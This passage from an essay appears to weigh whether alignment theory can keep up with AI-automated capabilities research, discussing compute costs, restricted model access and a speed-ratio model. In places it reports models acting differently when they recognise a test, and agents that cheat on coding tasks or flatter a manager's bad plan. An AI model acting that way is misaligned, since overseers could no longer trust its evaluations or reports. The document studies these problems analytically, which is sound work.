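Lucas Teixeira objected that the companies have the computing power. Once AI could automate research and development, he expected them to devote more of their computing power to their own projects than to customers, leaving outsiders unable to compete. Wentworth answered that at least five companies had plenty of computing power and that outsiders needed only one of them to sell access. He also doubted that computing power would limit alignment research.

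Thane Ruthenis thought companies might still stop offering their best models to the public. A model could become so useful for cyberattacks that selling it invited lawsuits and political pressure, or so productive that the company earned more by using it in-house. Companies might also sell access only to large, vetted customers. If progress accelerated enough, a model 90 days behind the leader could be as far behind as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4. GPT-4 came out about four years after GPT-2, so his example implies progress about 16 times as fast as in that period.

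Wentworth has been mostly right about access so far, but companies have begun to impose the kinds of restrictions Ruthenis expected. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations in September 2026 and promised paying ChatGPT users and outside developers access within days. The Free Press Journal reported that the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Google restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, according to Business Today. When OpenAI published the 722 manuscripts, it hadn't released the model behind them.

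Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities on frontier AI research and development. Deep learning theorists often train networks, change the training recipe and measure the results, just as AI developers do, so it may be hard to stop customers from building better models without also stopping theorists from studying how models learn.

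Teixeira's point about computing power matters more for some projects than others. In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Over a year of 250 working days, that is about $150,000 and $1.75 million. Resolution's base grant of $108 million would pay for about 20 people's AI use at the higher rate for three years, with almost nothing left for salaries.

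Useful research can be much cheaper. The agents that Chen and colleagues used cost about $4 an hour each in model usage, and each training run needed only one chip. Universities and nonprofits could afford a similar programme on small networks. Testing a theory on the largest training runs would cost too much for them, so that work would still need the support of company leaders.

The companies don't leave computing power idle for long. When OpenAI tightened security around Astra in August, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. Growth in reinforcement learning on other models made up about 85% of the decline. Theorists inside a company would have to compete with these other uses for chips.

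For small-model theory, Wentworth's advice to learn to direct AI researchers is probably better than waiting for a company to adopt the agenda. But Jurkovic's concern applies again once the theory is ready. The theory can make the decisive systems safer only if their developers use it, so a theorist who finished in time might still have no effect if they never explained the work to those developers.

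### Whether the theory would be finished in time

Automated researchers might speed up AI development even more than theory. Suppose that, when they arrive, the deadline is *G* years of AI progress away at today's pace and the theory needs *W* years of work at today's pace. If automation multiplies the speed of AI development by *a* and the speed of theory by *b*, the theory is ready in time when

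*b* ÷ *a* ≥ *W* ÷ *G*

With invented values of 10 years for *W* and 4 for *G*, theory must speed up at least 2.5 times as much as AI development, so if AI development becomes ten times as fast, theory must become at least 25 times as fast. Teixeira similarly said that the relative speed of alignment and capabilities is what matters. Human work before the handover reduces *W*, and two more years' worth of progress would lower the required ratio to 2. Slowing AI development after the handover reduces *a*, which lowers the speedup theory needs.

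Like Ord, Lermen expects automation to advance capabilities more than alignment. Developers can score an agent's code or mathematics and train it on those scores, and a model can't fake an ability it lacks. Honesty and willingness to accept correction are much harder to score. Models can also behave better when they recognise a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of this recognition in about 29% of test transcripts, although the model mentioned it in only about 1%. Alignment researchers also face open conceptual questions, such as what it means for a system to be aligned.

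Clark thinks AI advances mainly when people scale up a working system, see what breaks and fix it, with only an occasional radical idea. AI that is good at engineering could therefore improve its successors without being very creative. If deep learning theory depends more heavily on new concepts, AI development could speed up well before theory does.

Lermen also expects AI progress to become very fast once AI drives it. In his simple model, capability grows at a rate proportional to its current level, so growth is exponential. The model isn't strong evidence of a sudden acceleration, because computing power and algorithms have already been improving exponentially. Lermen acknowledges this objection and that bottlenecks such as slow experiments could hold progress back.

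Some alignment work can be scored, however. In an early study, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the somewhat more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that version's score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten failures in the study. Chen and colleagues warn that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure has no benchmark, and that some failures may appear only during tasks lasting days. They therefore think alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

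Even a good alignment method may not last through many generations of AI. Clark calculates that a method that is 99.9% accurate in each generation would be about 95% accurate after 50 generations and about 61% after 500. This assumes that errors accumulate and nobody corrects them, which is too pessimistic if people keep checking. But he sensibly concludes that people need a theoretical reason to expect a method to keep working as systems get smarter, which benchmark scores alone can't provide.

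Carlsmith replies more generally to the argument that automation favours capabilities. He argues that agents that cheat on coding tasks or flatter a manager's bad plan slow down capabilities research too, so companies have a commercial reason to make AIs' work easier to check. The methods they develop might also help with alignment. He cautions that this help could come too late in a period of rapid progress, and that even good automated alignment researchers could run out of time or computing power. OpenAI likewise hopes that automated researchers will help solve alignment, but says it can't assume that safety will keep pace.

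Deep learning science should suffer less from this imbalance than most alignment research because many of its claims are testable. But the easiest parts to automate include the search for better training recipes, which raises *a* as well as *b*. A company that asked automated researchers to advance the whole field might get dozens of rules like μP before one good definition of a feature. Theorists who want the work to help safety would need to direct the agents towards the questions that interpretability researchers need answered, even when other questions would give faster results.
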